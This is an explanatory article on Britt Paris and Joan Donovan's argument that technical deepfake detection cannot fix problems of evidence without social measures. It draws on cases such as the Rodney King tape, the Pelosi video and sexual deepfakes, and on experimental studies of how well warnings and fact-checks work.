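# Britt Paris's critique of technical detection fixes for deepfakes

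## What did Paris and Donovan argue about faked video and evidence?

A deepfake is video, audio or an image in which machine learning has generated or altered a person's face, body or voice. The first widely known examples, amateur face-swap videos, appeared in November 2017, and news coverage was soon predicting an "information apocalypse" in which no recording could prove anything. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), the information scholar Britt Paris and the sociologist Joan Donovan objected to this alarm, arguing that recordings have never proved anything by themselves. In their view, people with social and legal standing decide what a recording proves, and software that detects fakes does not change who has that power. They did not reject technical tools, but they thought such tools would fail or do harm unless combined with social measures.

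### The authors and their works

Paris trained as a journalist and worked for a few years in reporting and in photo and video editing before she turned to research. Her early academic work on gaps in official data about killings by police led her to ask what counts as evidence, who collects it, and whose knowledge is heard, questions she later applied to video. She joined Rutgers University in autumn 2019 and became an associate professor in spring 2025, according to Rutgers University's *Britt Paris* page. Donovan, who studies disinformation, has a doctorate in sociology and science studies from the University of California, San Diego, and has taught at Boston University since 2023. Both were affiliates of Data & Society, the research institute that published their report.

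The argument developed over about three years. In December 2018 Paris gave a talk to journalists in Philadelphia, *Britt Paris on media manipulation and the audiovisual fake* (2018), which she described as work in progress. She had collected 50 examples of audiovisual manipulation, her term for practices ranging from misleading edits to deepfakes, and had sorted them into six types by their makers' intent, their impact and their wider implications. In June 2019 she and Donovan published an article in Slate about "cheapfakes". The Data & Society report followed on 18 September 2019. Data & Society credits the two with coining the term "cheap fake", although the legal scholars Chesney, Citron and Jurecic (2019), in *About That Pelosi Video*, had already used it in a headline in late May.

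Paris returned to the subject alone in *Configuring Fakes* (2021), published in the journal *Social Media + Society*. By then she had more than 200 examples, dating from 2016 to 2021. The article includes a chart of false personation, meaning content that makes people appear to say or do things they didn't. The chart sorts the methods of making and spreading such content and sets out the resulting harms. The harms the article discusses include harassment, loss of privacy and silencing. Paris drew on more examples than she had in the talk, but the article was still a comparative case study. In the talk she said she had picked her examples as ideal cases of the social and political side of manipulation. Cases picked that way can show how manipulation works but not how common each kind is.

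### The spectrum from deepfake to cheap fake

A cheap fake is a deceptive recording made with simple tools or none. The Slate article's definition, which MIT's *Slowing down footage* quotes, covers speeding, slowing and cutting footage with free software, as well as "restaging or recontextualizing existing footage", which needs no software. Paris and Donovan placed deepfakes and cheap fakes on one spectrum. More people can use the methods that are technically easier.

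Fakes at the difficult end of the range use machine learning to generate or reshape a performance. In the comedian Jordan Peele's 2018 public service clip, for example, a synthetic Barack Obama delivers Peele's lines. This group also includes lip-syncing and face swaps, such as the early videos that put the actress Gal Gadot's face onto a pornographic performer's body. In June 2019 the artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe worked with the Israeli startup CannyAI to lip-sync news footage of Mark Zuckerberg so that he appeared to boast of controlling billions of people's stolen data. PBS's *Facebook’s Zuckerberg is the latest target of doctored video* noted that the voice did not sound much like his.

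Ordinary editing programs, such as Adobe Premiere Pro or Sony Vegas Pro, come further along the spectrum. People can use them to splice a clip, as an Infowars contributor did with footage of the reporter Jim Acosta, or to change its speed, as someone did with the 2019 video that made Nancy Pelosi sound drunk. A lookalike video requires only a camera and a person who resembles the target. At the far end, people mislabel footage without editing it. In Paris and Donovan's example, people in rural India passed off a video of one event as proof of child kidnappings, and violence followed. A forensic examiner would find no trace of editing in such a clip, which Paris and Donovan say has "no pixels out of order".

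Paris and Donovan's spectrum is now partly out of date. In 2019 they could describe deepfakes as the least publicly accessible way to deceive, though Paris had told her Philadelphia audience a year earlier that consumer versions of the software were already in circulation. Technically sophisticated methods have since become easier to access. TechRound, a British business site, lists as a "cheapfake" a YouTube clip about the actor Mark Wahlberg in a talk-show row that never took place. The clip combined a still image with an AI voice reading a script, and it reached 460,000 viewers. It is a deepfake by the definitions above, since a machine generated the voice, yet it took almost no skill to make. Paris and Donovan's account of the cheapfake end of the spectrum still holds, because relabelled footage is as easy to produce as it was in 2019.

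### How a recording becomes evidence

For Paris and Donovan, the politics of evidence is at stake. They use the term for the struggle over what counts as proof, who may interpret it and whose interpretation prevails. Their argument starts from the difference between a recording and a fact. A video file does not establish when or where someone shot it, what happened before the camera started, or what a gesture in it means. Somebody has to supply that context and persuade others to accept it. "Media requires social work for it to be considered as evidence," they write.

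Paris and Donovan argue that experts' standing gives them influence over what everyone else takes to be true. In a courtroom these experts are lawyers, police witnesses and forensic examiners, and in the news they are reporters and editors. When a new medium arrives, people question again who should have that standing, and trusted institutions step in to rewrite the rules. Paris and Donovan worry about who gains when this happens. If the expert serves people who are already powerful, they write, "power is consolidated, regardless of what 'reality' is captured in media". They name people of color, women and LGBTQA+ people as groups who have little say over the rules and are left exposed.

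It is fairly easy to accept that recordings need interpreters. The claim that those interpreters usually serve the powerful is a historical one, and the report relies on history to support it. According to the summary in Schiffer (2019), *AI can’t protect us from deepfakes, argues new report*, when American judges began to admit photographs in the 1850s, people distrusted the new technology and preferred witnesses and written records. Realism alone did not get photographs accepted in court. The episode is good evidence that recordings depend on people to interpret them, but weaker evidence that the interpreters serve the powerful, since suspicion of a new kind of proof could protect a poor defendant as easily as a rich one.

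The 1991 Gulf War is a better case for the second claim. American television showed real pictures of the war around the clock, but reporters left out the starkly uneven death toll between American and Iraqi forces, so viewers saw a contest between evenly matched opponents. Paris and Donovan argue that the selection and commentary misled people, and large media companies controlled both.

In a 2018 talk, Paris said that professionals controlled the making and distribution of film and video for most of the twentieth century, and that their work often served to justify colonialism and misogyny. Cheap cameras and editing software seemed likely to change that. In 2004 the media scholar Henry Jenkins welcomed "Photoshop for democracy", citing a doctored picture of George W. Bush, Colin Powell and Donald Rumsfeld as the Three Stooges. But wider access to the tools did not by itself change who got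 hurt. Paris thought events had disappointed Jenkins, since white supremacists and misogynist trolls had taken up the same playful methods.

### Rodney King and Jim Acosta

Shortly after midnight on 3 March 1991, Los Angeles police stopped Rodney King, a 25-year-old Black motorist, after a chase of about 15 minutes. Kim writes in *Alternative Truths* that three officers kicked him at least seven times, shot him four times with a Taser and hit him 56 times with nightsticks while a sergeant and 17 others watched. The original report attributed his facial cuts to "contact with asphalt" and called them minor. A bystander filmed the beating, and prosecutors showed the video to a jury.

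The footage was genuine, and the defence never needed to dispute that. Its lawyers played the video in slow motion, which made King's involuntary movements under the blows look like jerks, and some viewers thought he was trying to get up. The lawyers then asked the officers, moment by moment, whether King was obeying the order to stay down. This made the accused officers the expert interpreters of the evidence against them. The jury did not convict, and a white juror said afterwards that the slowed video "made all the difference".

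One juror's recollection is weak evidence for a claim about what decided a trial. The 1993 federal trial is stronger evidence that interpretation mattered, because the jury saw the same footage, heard a different case built around it, and convicted two of the officers.

In the Acosta affair, the footage did change slightly. In November 2018 Acosta, then CNN's White House correspondent, had a brief tussle with an intern over a microphone during a press conference. Paris traced the altered video to a conservative outlet, For America, which posted a short piece of the C-SPAN broadcast as a GIF, a silent looping image format. Paul Joseph Watson of Infowars then edited the GIF back into the C-SPAN footage. About ten hours after the press conference, the press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, posted the result on Twitter to justify taking away Acosta's press pass. Converting video to a GIF drops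 frames, so Acosta's arm appeared to move more abruptly than it really had. The video also lacked the original sound, which gave no hint of a struggle. Hundreds of thousands of people saw the tweet that day, mostly on phones.

Paris took the missing sound as a sign of intent to deceive. That is plausible, but GIFs never carry sound, and Watson published a picture of his editing panel in his own defence. The clip's effect is easier to establish than the motive behind it. Commenters split along party lines, with some calling the liberal media liars and others accusing the White House of trying to cripple the press. Few seem to have changed their minds because of the clip.

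The affair also shows the social work involved in challenging a video. Reporters traced the clip back through its sources and pressed Watson to explain it, CNN sued, and about two weeks later the White House restored the pass. Paris praised the press for this. It helped that the target was a large news company with lawyers and an audience, neither of which a private person in Acosta's position would have had.

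### The report's four conclusions

Paris and Donovan drew four conclusions from this history, which *Deepfakes and cheap fakes*, the report's entry in an Australian policy library, sets out:

- Powerful groups have long defended their privileges by deciding what counts as evidence.
- Only technical and social solutions together can deal with the violence that audiovisual manipulation does.
- The public cannot gain control over these technologies while structural inequality goes unaddressed.
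- The violence will continue unless the groups most vulnerable to it can influence public media systems.

The second conclusion is milder than Paris's position nine months earlier. In Philadelphia she had called the push to "verify everything" suspect because people would lose privacy, and had said that solutions needed to address social structures and practices. The report still raises the privacy concern but accepts a role for technical tools. When it came out, Robert Chesney, one of the legal scholars best known for warning about deepfakes, told Schiffer that he found the privacy objection "unpersuasive". He and Paris agreed that some technical fix was necessary and that it had to work alongside the law, but they disagreed about what harm it would do and to whom.

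The last two conclusions differ in kind from the first. The King and Gulf War cases concern who has controlled evidence in the past, but they don't show that giving vulnerable groups a say would reduce the harm, or that nothing else would. That may be right, but the report bases it more on a political judgment about where power comes from than on any comparison of places that did and didn't give these groups a say.

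### Did video ever stand on its own?

Even if recordings have always depended on interpreters, the philosopher Regina Rini has given a serious reason to think deepfakes are worse than earlier disputes over recorded evidence. Most of what people know about distant events comes from testimony, which is only as reliable as the people who give it. On Rini's view, a recording offers something closer to seeing for oneself, and so gives knowledge that does not depend on trusting anyone. Recordings also discourage false testimony, because they can expose it and speakers know that a recording might exist. Rini calls this an "epistemic backstop". If convincing fakes become common, people lose recordings as a check on testimony, and with them some of their grounds for trusting witnesses.

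Paris and Donovan use the King case to support their argument, but it fits Rini's account fairly well until the trial began. The police had recorded King's injuries as a few minor cuts, and without the bystander's tape it would have been his word against theirs.

Joshua Habgood-Coote, also a philosopher, replies that the backstop was always social. Viewers could rely on photographs and film because the people who made and published them mostly followed norms about staging, retouching and captions, and because others punished them when they didn't. Faked photographs are nearly as old as photography, yet people kept using photographs as evidence. He also objects to commentators who present technology as both the cause of a coming collapse and the only thing that can prevent it. His position is close to Paris and Donovan's, but he adds an account of why it was reasonable to trust recordings.

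The reply is convincing about the past but less reassuring about recordings made by people with no reputation to lose. A newspaper photographer who fakes a picture risks a career, while someone posting anonymously risks very little. That was already true of anonymous cheap fakes, which is a point in Habgood-Coote's favor. But a false caption can only misrepresent an event that somebody filmed, whereas a deepfake can fabricate the event itself.

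Early experience favored the calmer view. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) called the fears about deepfakes of politicians a "damp squib" and described the fake videos of Presidents Zelensky and Putin as too crude to take seriously. But that assessment dates from January 2023, and arguments based on poor quality soon become outdated in this field. *The tensions of deepfakes* (2023), a study of bodies, politics and ideas of objectivity, takes a middle position, in which deepfakes both break with and continue the older politics of images. More recently, Gavin Wilde of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the guest in Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025), *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, has written of an "institutional backstop". The phrase applies Rini's idea to the institutions that vouch for a recording rather than to the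 recording itself.

TRUE, a British-based research project, studies how people judge footage shot by members of the public. Its researchers staged a fictional criminal trial around a real video of an airstrike in Yemen, showed it to mock jurors and analysed the transcripts of their deliberations. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* reports that the jurors generally took the video to be authentic because they trusted the expert witnesses. Deepfakes were not central to their discussions, which focused more on whether the evidence was strong enough. The study is a direct example of the social work involved in treating video as evidence. It also supports Paris and Donovan's concern, because an expert's mistake would probably mislead jurors who rely on that expert.

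In the project's online studies, people who looked at real footage from the conflict in Syria did not start from disbelief. They checked background voices, bystanders and the technical quality of the video, much as an investigative journalist would, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Trust in Evidence in an Era of Deepfakes*. So viewers do get information from the recording itself, as Rini says, even if they need learned habits to do so.

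### The liar's dividend

Chesney and his fellow legal scholar Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The excuse becomes more believable as the public hears more about convincing fakes, so warnings about deepfakes may add to the dividend. The idea fits Paris and Donovan's argument because the excuse works only for someone whose denial others take seriously. A senator caught on tape can call a press conference to denounce it, while the person who filmed it may have no way to respond.

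The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether the excuse works in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, then saw a hypothetical response from the politician. In some versions the politician claimed that the story was misinformation, either by stressing that nobody can know what is true any more or by rallying supporters against hostile opponents. Both kinds of claim raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did when the scandal was reported in text, but they were largely ineffective against video.

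This result is a problem for the more alarming predictions, and for a strong reading of Paris and Donovan. If social standing determined what people believe, a politician's denial should have helped somewhat against video too. Instead, participants gave weight to the footage itself. Habgood-Coote could answer that they were applying a norm about video that still held at the time. The study appeared in the American Political Science Review in early 2024 and its experiments were run earlier, so participants had seen far fewer convincing generated videos than viewers have in 2026.

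## Why would better detection not be enough?

### How detectors and provenance records work

Most deepfake detectors are classifiers, programs that learn to tell real recordings from generated ones by training on thousands of labelled examples of each. When someone submits a new video, the program usually scores each frame or stretch of sound and combines the results into one score, often between 0 and 1. The user picks the threshold above which a video is flagged as fake. At 0.5 the tool will catch more fakes than at 0.9, but it will also flag more genuine recordings.

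Some detection tools examine features an expert could name. CNTI's *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*, a guide for people who work on news policy, lists shadows, geometry, pixels, oddities in the sound and hidden watermarks. Other tools rely on statistical patterns that are hard to describe. In both cases, a tool's score measures how closely a file resembles the fakes its developers had. A newer generator may leave different traces, and the compression that platforms apply to uploads can erase the traces a tool was built to find. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean there is a 90% chance the video is fake.

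Provenance systems record a file's origin and edits instead of searching for signs of fakery. At capture, the camera or app computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and cryptographically signs it, along with details such as the time, place and device. If anyone later changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. Editing software that follows the same standard as the camera or app adds a signed entry for each change. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, which the company Truepic built for human rights defenders, and recommend an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

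A valid record is good evidence of where a file came from, but a missing one shows very little because most genuine recordings have none. A screenshot discards the record, and a platform can strip it while processing an upload. AI companies also embed watermarks in their generators' output, which mark the synthetic files instead of the genuine ones. People can easily remove every known kind of watermark, according to Daepp and colleagues, although many creators leave a default one in place.

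### Fakes with nothing synthetic in them

On 30 December 2019 Joe Biden, then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, spoke for more than an hour in Derry, New Hampshire. A woman asked about his work on sexual assault and domestic violence, and he talked for about ten minutes about a culture that had long tolerated both. He said it was "our English jurisprudential culture, our European culture, that says it's all right", and that it did not come from Africa or Asia.

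Someone cut 18 seconds out of the ABC News footage and dropped the last five words and the opening remark about changing the culture. What was left sounded like a boast about European civilisation. AP's *Video Edited to Suggest Biden Made Racist Remark* (2020) reported more than a million views on a single tweet. Donald Trump retweeted one of the posts, according to FactCheck.org's *Social Media Video Strips Context From Biden Remark*.

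In *Statement of Joan Donovan PhD*, Donovan told a congressional subcommittee that platforms refused to take the clip down because it came from unaltered footage. A detector would have correctly found no manipulation. A provenance record might have helped slightly by pointing viewers to the full broadcast, but only if the person who cut the clip had kept the record and viewers had then watched the rest.

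A correct result can even help the deceiver. In 2024 a video circulated in Britain of the Labour MP Rachael Maskell telling a crowd that the country must "keep going" with mass migration. It looked like a deepfake because her lips seemed out of sync with her words and the BBC logo seemed to move. Verdict, a business and technology site, explained that the video was genuine but came from a 2015 rally. Anyone who used a good detector would have learned that the video was real and might not have checked further. Fact-checkers cited by CNTI tend to consider material taken out of context a more serious threat than deepfakes.

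Many synthetic recordings deceive nobody. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in a WIRED database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read his typed messages to voters. A perfect detector would flag those recordings but not the Biden clip.

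For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what the same deception would have cost without AI, for example by using a photo editor or a voice actor. None of their estimates exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, which found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 American election. The cost figures are only estimates, and a database of known cases leaves out any fake good enough to escape notice. Still, the results are close to what Paris and Donovan would have predicted.

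AI fakes are now cheap as well. The New Orleans magician who cloned Biden's voice for a robocall in January 2024 said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Ingram notes in *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem* that a tool for generating news-anchor videos cost as little as $24 a month at around the same time. These prices weaken the conclusion that AI changes little, although the finding that deceivers could have managed without AI still stands. A few hundred dollars is trivial for one fake, but a thousand fakes cost $300,000 at $300 each and only $1,000 at $1 each. The seven-to-one ratio probably won't last either, because people will use the quickest method, which is increasingly often a generator.

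Kapoor and Narayanan argue that making misinformation was never the bottleneck, because someone still has to get it in front of people, and most of those who accept it already agree with it. Daepp and colleagues disagree in part. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Campaigns in India got around limits on distribution by paying influencers and content farms, or by messaging voters directly. AI also let them post the same message in hundreds of wordings, so that neither spam filters nor fact-checkers recognised a coordinated campaign. This is a real change since 2019, but a tool that looks for faked faces would not detect it.

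### Does exposing a fake undo it?

The 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi contained technical traces of editing, and analysts found them quickly. Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, spoke at a conference on 22 May, and within hours a slowed video of the speech was on Facebook. Journalists at the Washington Post and outside researchers worked out that it ran at about 75% of the original speed. According to The Independent's *'Sexist' videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral*, the editor also seemed to have adjusted her pitch, since slowing a voice deepens it.

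The Post published its warning hours before Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, tweeted the video on 23 May. YouTube banned it. Facebook left it up, recommended it less and added a note that fact-checkers had found it misleading. The video drew more than 2 million views, according to FactCheck.org's *Manipulated Video Targeting Pelosi Goes Viral*. That evening, Trump himself tweeted a different clip, a Fox News montage of about 30 seconds showing Pelosi's pauses and stumbles from a 21-minute briefing.

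Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, pointed out in the Southeast Missourian's *Dumbfakes may become pervasive* that the original footage behind the slowed video of Nancy Pelosi was easy to find, but people still believed the fake. The fact-checker Alan Duke (2020) wrote in *Video Does Not Show Nancy Pelosi Is Blowed Out Of Her Mind* that his company, Lead Stories, had slowed the video's spread, though he has an interest in saying so. View counts can't show whether he was right, because they include people who watched out of curiosity about the controversy. Twitter's co-founder Biz Stone said that only 300 people on Twitter had watched the video before news outlets covered it, a figure that Chesney and colleagues repeat. If Stone was right, the debunking brought the video much of its audience there. Another slowed Pelosi video appeared in 2020. Facebook labelled it "partly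 false", and it reached 2.4 million views, according to The Daily Dot's *Facebook debunked a 'drunk' Nancy Pelosi video*. The article doesn't separate the views before the label from those after.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning in a way the Pelosi case can't. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a hidden-camera video of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some saw a deepfake and others saw an actor's real performance of the same script. Before the video, some participants read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. The table gives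 the share of each group who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake (experiment 1) | not tested | not tested | 53.3% |
| Official, deepfake (experiment 2) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real footage (experiment 2) | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake (experiment 3) | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
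| Influencer, real footage (experiment 3) | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

For comparison, some participants in the first two experiments saw a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession, and only 12% and 10.4% of them judged the official guilty based on the video. So the specific warning helped a good deal, but about half the viewers still relied on a recording with no value as evidence. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who accepted that the video was a deepfake still used it to find the official guilty.

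These numbers may exaggerate the problem. The official is fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Some may have treated his confession as part of the story, as they would in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they can't rule this out.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Everyone read a 399-word briefing on a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Viewers who had read a warning still thought the politician guiltier than people who saw no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions, but even with the warning, this only cut the video's effect by about half. However,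 the warning described the content as "likely to be false", so a little lingering suspicion was not unreasonable.

Fact-checks may work better than labels. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos damaged the politician's reputation whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes gave people false memories of political scandals, but a follow-up with 300 participants found no lasting effect after the researchers explained the deception.

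Michael Hameleers and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Their American deepfake showed Pelosi appearing to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Most viewers found it hard to believe, and a point-by-point fact-check made it less believable. But their opinion of her fell, and the fact-check did not restore it. The effect had mostly faded by the end of the week, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026).

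The experiments support a modest version of the objection. Telling people that a video is fake reduces its influence but often doesn't eliminate it, and a full explanation seems to work better than a label. Sexual deepfakes are a separate problem because they do harm even when everyone knows they are fake. Detection is still useful, since someone has to establish that a video is false before anyone can write a fact-check.

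### What checking costs in privacy

Paris's third objection, as she told Schiffer, is that new technical models give companies an opportunity to collect images of every kind and "create a repository of online life". She said such tools might help some people and make things worse for others. Robert Chesney accepted that without regulation private companies would get access to more information, but he was not persuaded that this was "inherently bad".

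They were partly arguing about different things. Paris's complaint was about who would be harmed, and data collection can hurt particular people without being bad in itself. But she didn't point to a case in which a detection company had misused its data, and how much privacy people lose depends on how the system is designed. A newsroom can run a detector on its own computers without keeping any data, and a platform that scans every upload already holds those uploads. Training raises a stronger privacy concern, because developers need huge numbers of real faces and voices, and few of the people they belong to will have agreed to their use.

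Provenance raises a harder problem because it can expose the person who made a recording. A signed record of time, place and device would have made the tape of Rodney King's beating easier to authenticate, but it could also have led the police to the man who filmed it. Daepp and colleagues found the same problem with tools for generating fakes. Indian fact-checkers noticed that people used the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs less for fakes once it began to charge $1 a month. The price was negligible, but paying it tied each user to an identifiable account. The researchers recommend more such traceability but warn that governments could use it to suppress speech.

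Even so, both Paris and Chesney wanted some technical fix. Chesney added that the aim should be to limit the harm, since deepfakes would not disappear.

### What detection is good for

People are bad at spotting deepfakes unaided. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If software can do better, courts and newsrooms have good reason to want it.

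Besides reading a score, forensic examiners can ask for the original file, compare it with other footage of the same event and explain their reasoning under cross-examination. The analysis of the Pelosi video was this kind of work. It let reporters state exactly what the editor had done, which is more useful to readers than a general warning.

Fact-checkers often don't need detection software. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told Daepp and colleagues that she knew a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party was fake because news outlets around the world would have reported a real endorsement. That reasoning works for famous people, but a schoolteacher whose voice turns up on a racist recording can't cite a lack of news coverage as evidence that it's fake. For her, a forensic report may be the only independent evidence available. Paris and Donovan wanted to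 protect people without standing, and a technical tool could help do that here if she can afford an examiner and her employer will listen.

Screening at scale is harder because, when deepfakes are rare, even a low error rate on genuine videos can produce more false flags than correct ones. A hypothetical detector catches 95% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine videos. If a newsroom gives it 1,000 suspicious files, half of them fake, it flags 475 fakes and 10 genuine videos, so about 98% of its flags are correct. If a platform runs it on a million uploads, of which 1,000 are deepfakes, it flags 950 deepfakes and 19,980 genuine videos, so fewer than 5% of its flags are correct. The platform could sensibly use these flags to decide which videos human moderators review first, but if it removed flagged videos automatically, most of those removed would be genuine.

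The mistakes might also fall unevenly across groups. A detector trained mainly on light-skinned faces and English speech may wrongly flag genuine videos of other people more often, and a low average error rate can hide this. Human viewers can also judge speakers unevenly. In the first experiment by Spearing and colleagues, the British participants were less likely to suspect the deepfake witness when she spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one, perhaps because they were less sure how an Indian accent should sound. Wrongly flagging a genuine video can also lead people to discount it. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real footage of the official was a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The drop was much smaller for the influencer, and the change in guilt ratings there was not statistically significant. If a genuine video of police violence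 were wrongly labeled a deepfake, some viewers could discount it in the same way.

Software can match copies of a clip more easily than it can judge an original, and matching also works on cheap fakes. Once a person has decided that a clip is misleading, a platform can compute its fingerprint, find other uploads of the same file and share the fingerprint with other companies, as Chesney and colleagues described in 2019. TikTok already had a system for detecting duplicates when the second slowed Pelosi video appeared, according to The Day's *Another fake Pelosi video goes viral on Facebook*. Software could have found copies of the Biden clip after a person judged it misleading, though it could not have made that judgment itself.

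Daepp and colleagues arrive at a similar division of labor between social and technical defences, which they call "necessary complements", and they cite Paris and Donovan in support. The Indian creators they interviewed mostly avoided deceptive deepfakes because they feared arrest or the loss of a reputation that earned them money. One began visibly watermarking his work after a scandal over a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna. These pressures did little to restrain anonymous troll groups, content farms or anyone working from abroad. For those cases, the researchers want technical help, such as detection across whole sets of posts, provenance for genuine footage and visible records of an account's past behavior.

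Their evidence is limited because they interviewed no creators in Taiwan, and creators talking to researchers have reason to stress their own scruples. But their account explains why political deepfakes were rarer in 2024 than people had feared, while deepfake scams and sexual deepfakes flourished. Scammers are already breaking the law, so using AI adds little to their risk. The makers of sexual deepfakes have no public reputation to protect, and they often work where the law is unclear or nobody enforces it.

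## Why do removal rules and lawsuits fail many of the people targeted?

People targeted by sexual deepfakes often have few ways to stop them spreading. Two days after the 2019 report came out, Britt Paris discussed their situation in a Daily News article, *The deeper danger of deepfakes* (2019). She argued that the press worried too much about fakes of politicians, and that the most vulnerable people are those who can't control what counts as evidence about them. She did not expect the courts to solve this problem. A judge may find a faked image defamatory and order its removal, but the victim first needs the money and time to sue, and clearing an image from every platform is difficult even with a court order.

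### Harm without deception

Many makers of sexual deepfakes don't try to fool anyone. In her 2018 talk, Paris said early face-swap videos would not convince a viewer who looked closely, and that convincing people was not necessarily the point. Some forums openly label the material as fake. One site studied in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) has a section called "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" with more than 104,000 posts.

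Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, explain the harm of sexual deepfakes through Danielle Citron's idea of "intimate privacy", the norms that govern access to a person's body, desires and intimate life. Someone who makes a sexual fake breaks those norms whether or not viewers believe it. A woman's colleagues may know she never posed for the image and still think of it when they meet her. Posters often add her name or other identifying details, which brings harassment and stalking. Proving that the image is fake would not undo these harms.

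Paris also pointed out that a face-swapped video involves two people, whom she called the "face actor" and the "body actor", which makes litigation very difficult. The performer may have agreed to the original film but not to this use of it. The woman whose face appears agreed to neither, yet she usually has no rights in the footage. The distinction only partly applies to newer tools. An "undress" program generates a body to fit an ordinary photo, and other tools generate the whole scene. That leaves one obvious victim instead of two, but no film studio with a copyright to enforce.

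### The three cases in Paris's article

Noelle Martin, a young Australian, discovered that someone had photoshopped her face onto pornographic images. Strangers harassed her, and she feared for her job prospects. Paris writes that Martin made this discovery in 2016, when she was 17 and still at school, but Martin has said she made it several years earlier.

Paris's second case is Leila de Lima, a Philippine senator and critic of President Rodrigo Duterte. Duterte's allies used talk of an alleged sex video to discredit her in 2016, and police arrested her in February 2017 on drug charges, which she denied. Paris overstated the video's role by writing that Duterte's legal counsel used a faked sex video in 2016 as evidence to justify imprisoning her.

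The third is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, whom Paris described as a target of blackmail. Ayyub herself described something closer to a campaign of humiliation. In April 2018, after she had criticised the ruling party, a pornographic video with her face on it spread from phone to phone.

Of the three cases, only Ayyub's clearly involved a deepfake. Martin's harassers used ordinary photo editing, and Paris noted that people who attack female politicians and activists often just film a lookalike. The cases support her view that the technology matters less than who is targeted. They fit less well with her contrast between politicians and the powerless, since de Lima held national office and Ayyub had an international audience, yet both were targeted. Their power did give them a better chance of being heard afterwards.

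### Who is targeted now

Recent counts of politicians show the same pattern. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites in late September 2026 for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, about one in six of the parliament's women. An earlier audit of national parliaments found a 33-fold gap between women and men, which widened with seniority. The figure of 50 is uncertain because it includes dead links and pages that may never have held an image. The researchers found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to an undressing app.

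The media personality Paris Hilton said in November 2026 that her team had found sexual deepfakes of 83 of the 156 women it counted in the US Congress. The figure comes from YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), an article on an activist site. In December 2024, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, had identified such deepfakes of 25 congresswomen on 11 websites. The two teams may have searched different places, so the difference does not reliably measure growth.

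Most victims are probably not famous. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected posts from a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make sexual images. In 41 days they identified 24,105 AI-made items, of which 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. They contrast this with 4.7% in earlier research, but much of that research looked at MrDeepfakes, which allowed only celebrity targets, so part of the apparent shift comes from studying a different site. They also used software to classify who was famous, and it was right on 88 of 100 test images. Even so, users of the board asked for images of non-celebrities nearly three times as often as for images of celebrities.

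People still quote a 2019 estimate by the company Deeptrace that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. At the time, hobbyists made most deepfakes with face-swapping software. Readers can't infer today's share from that estimate, because people now also use generators for advertising, jokes and fraud.

Nobody knows the total number of victims. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that more than 2.3 million women had intimate images shared without their consent, according to Harlan and colleagues, but the agency doesn't separate real images from fakes. Surveys miss people who don't know an image of them exists, and searches of public websites miss private groups and disappearing messages. Some victims find an image and decide not to report it, and the new US removal law doesn't require platforms to publish figures on the reports they receive.

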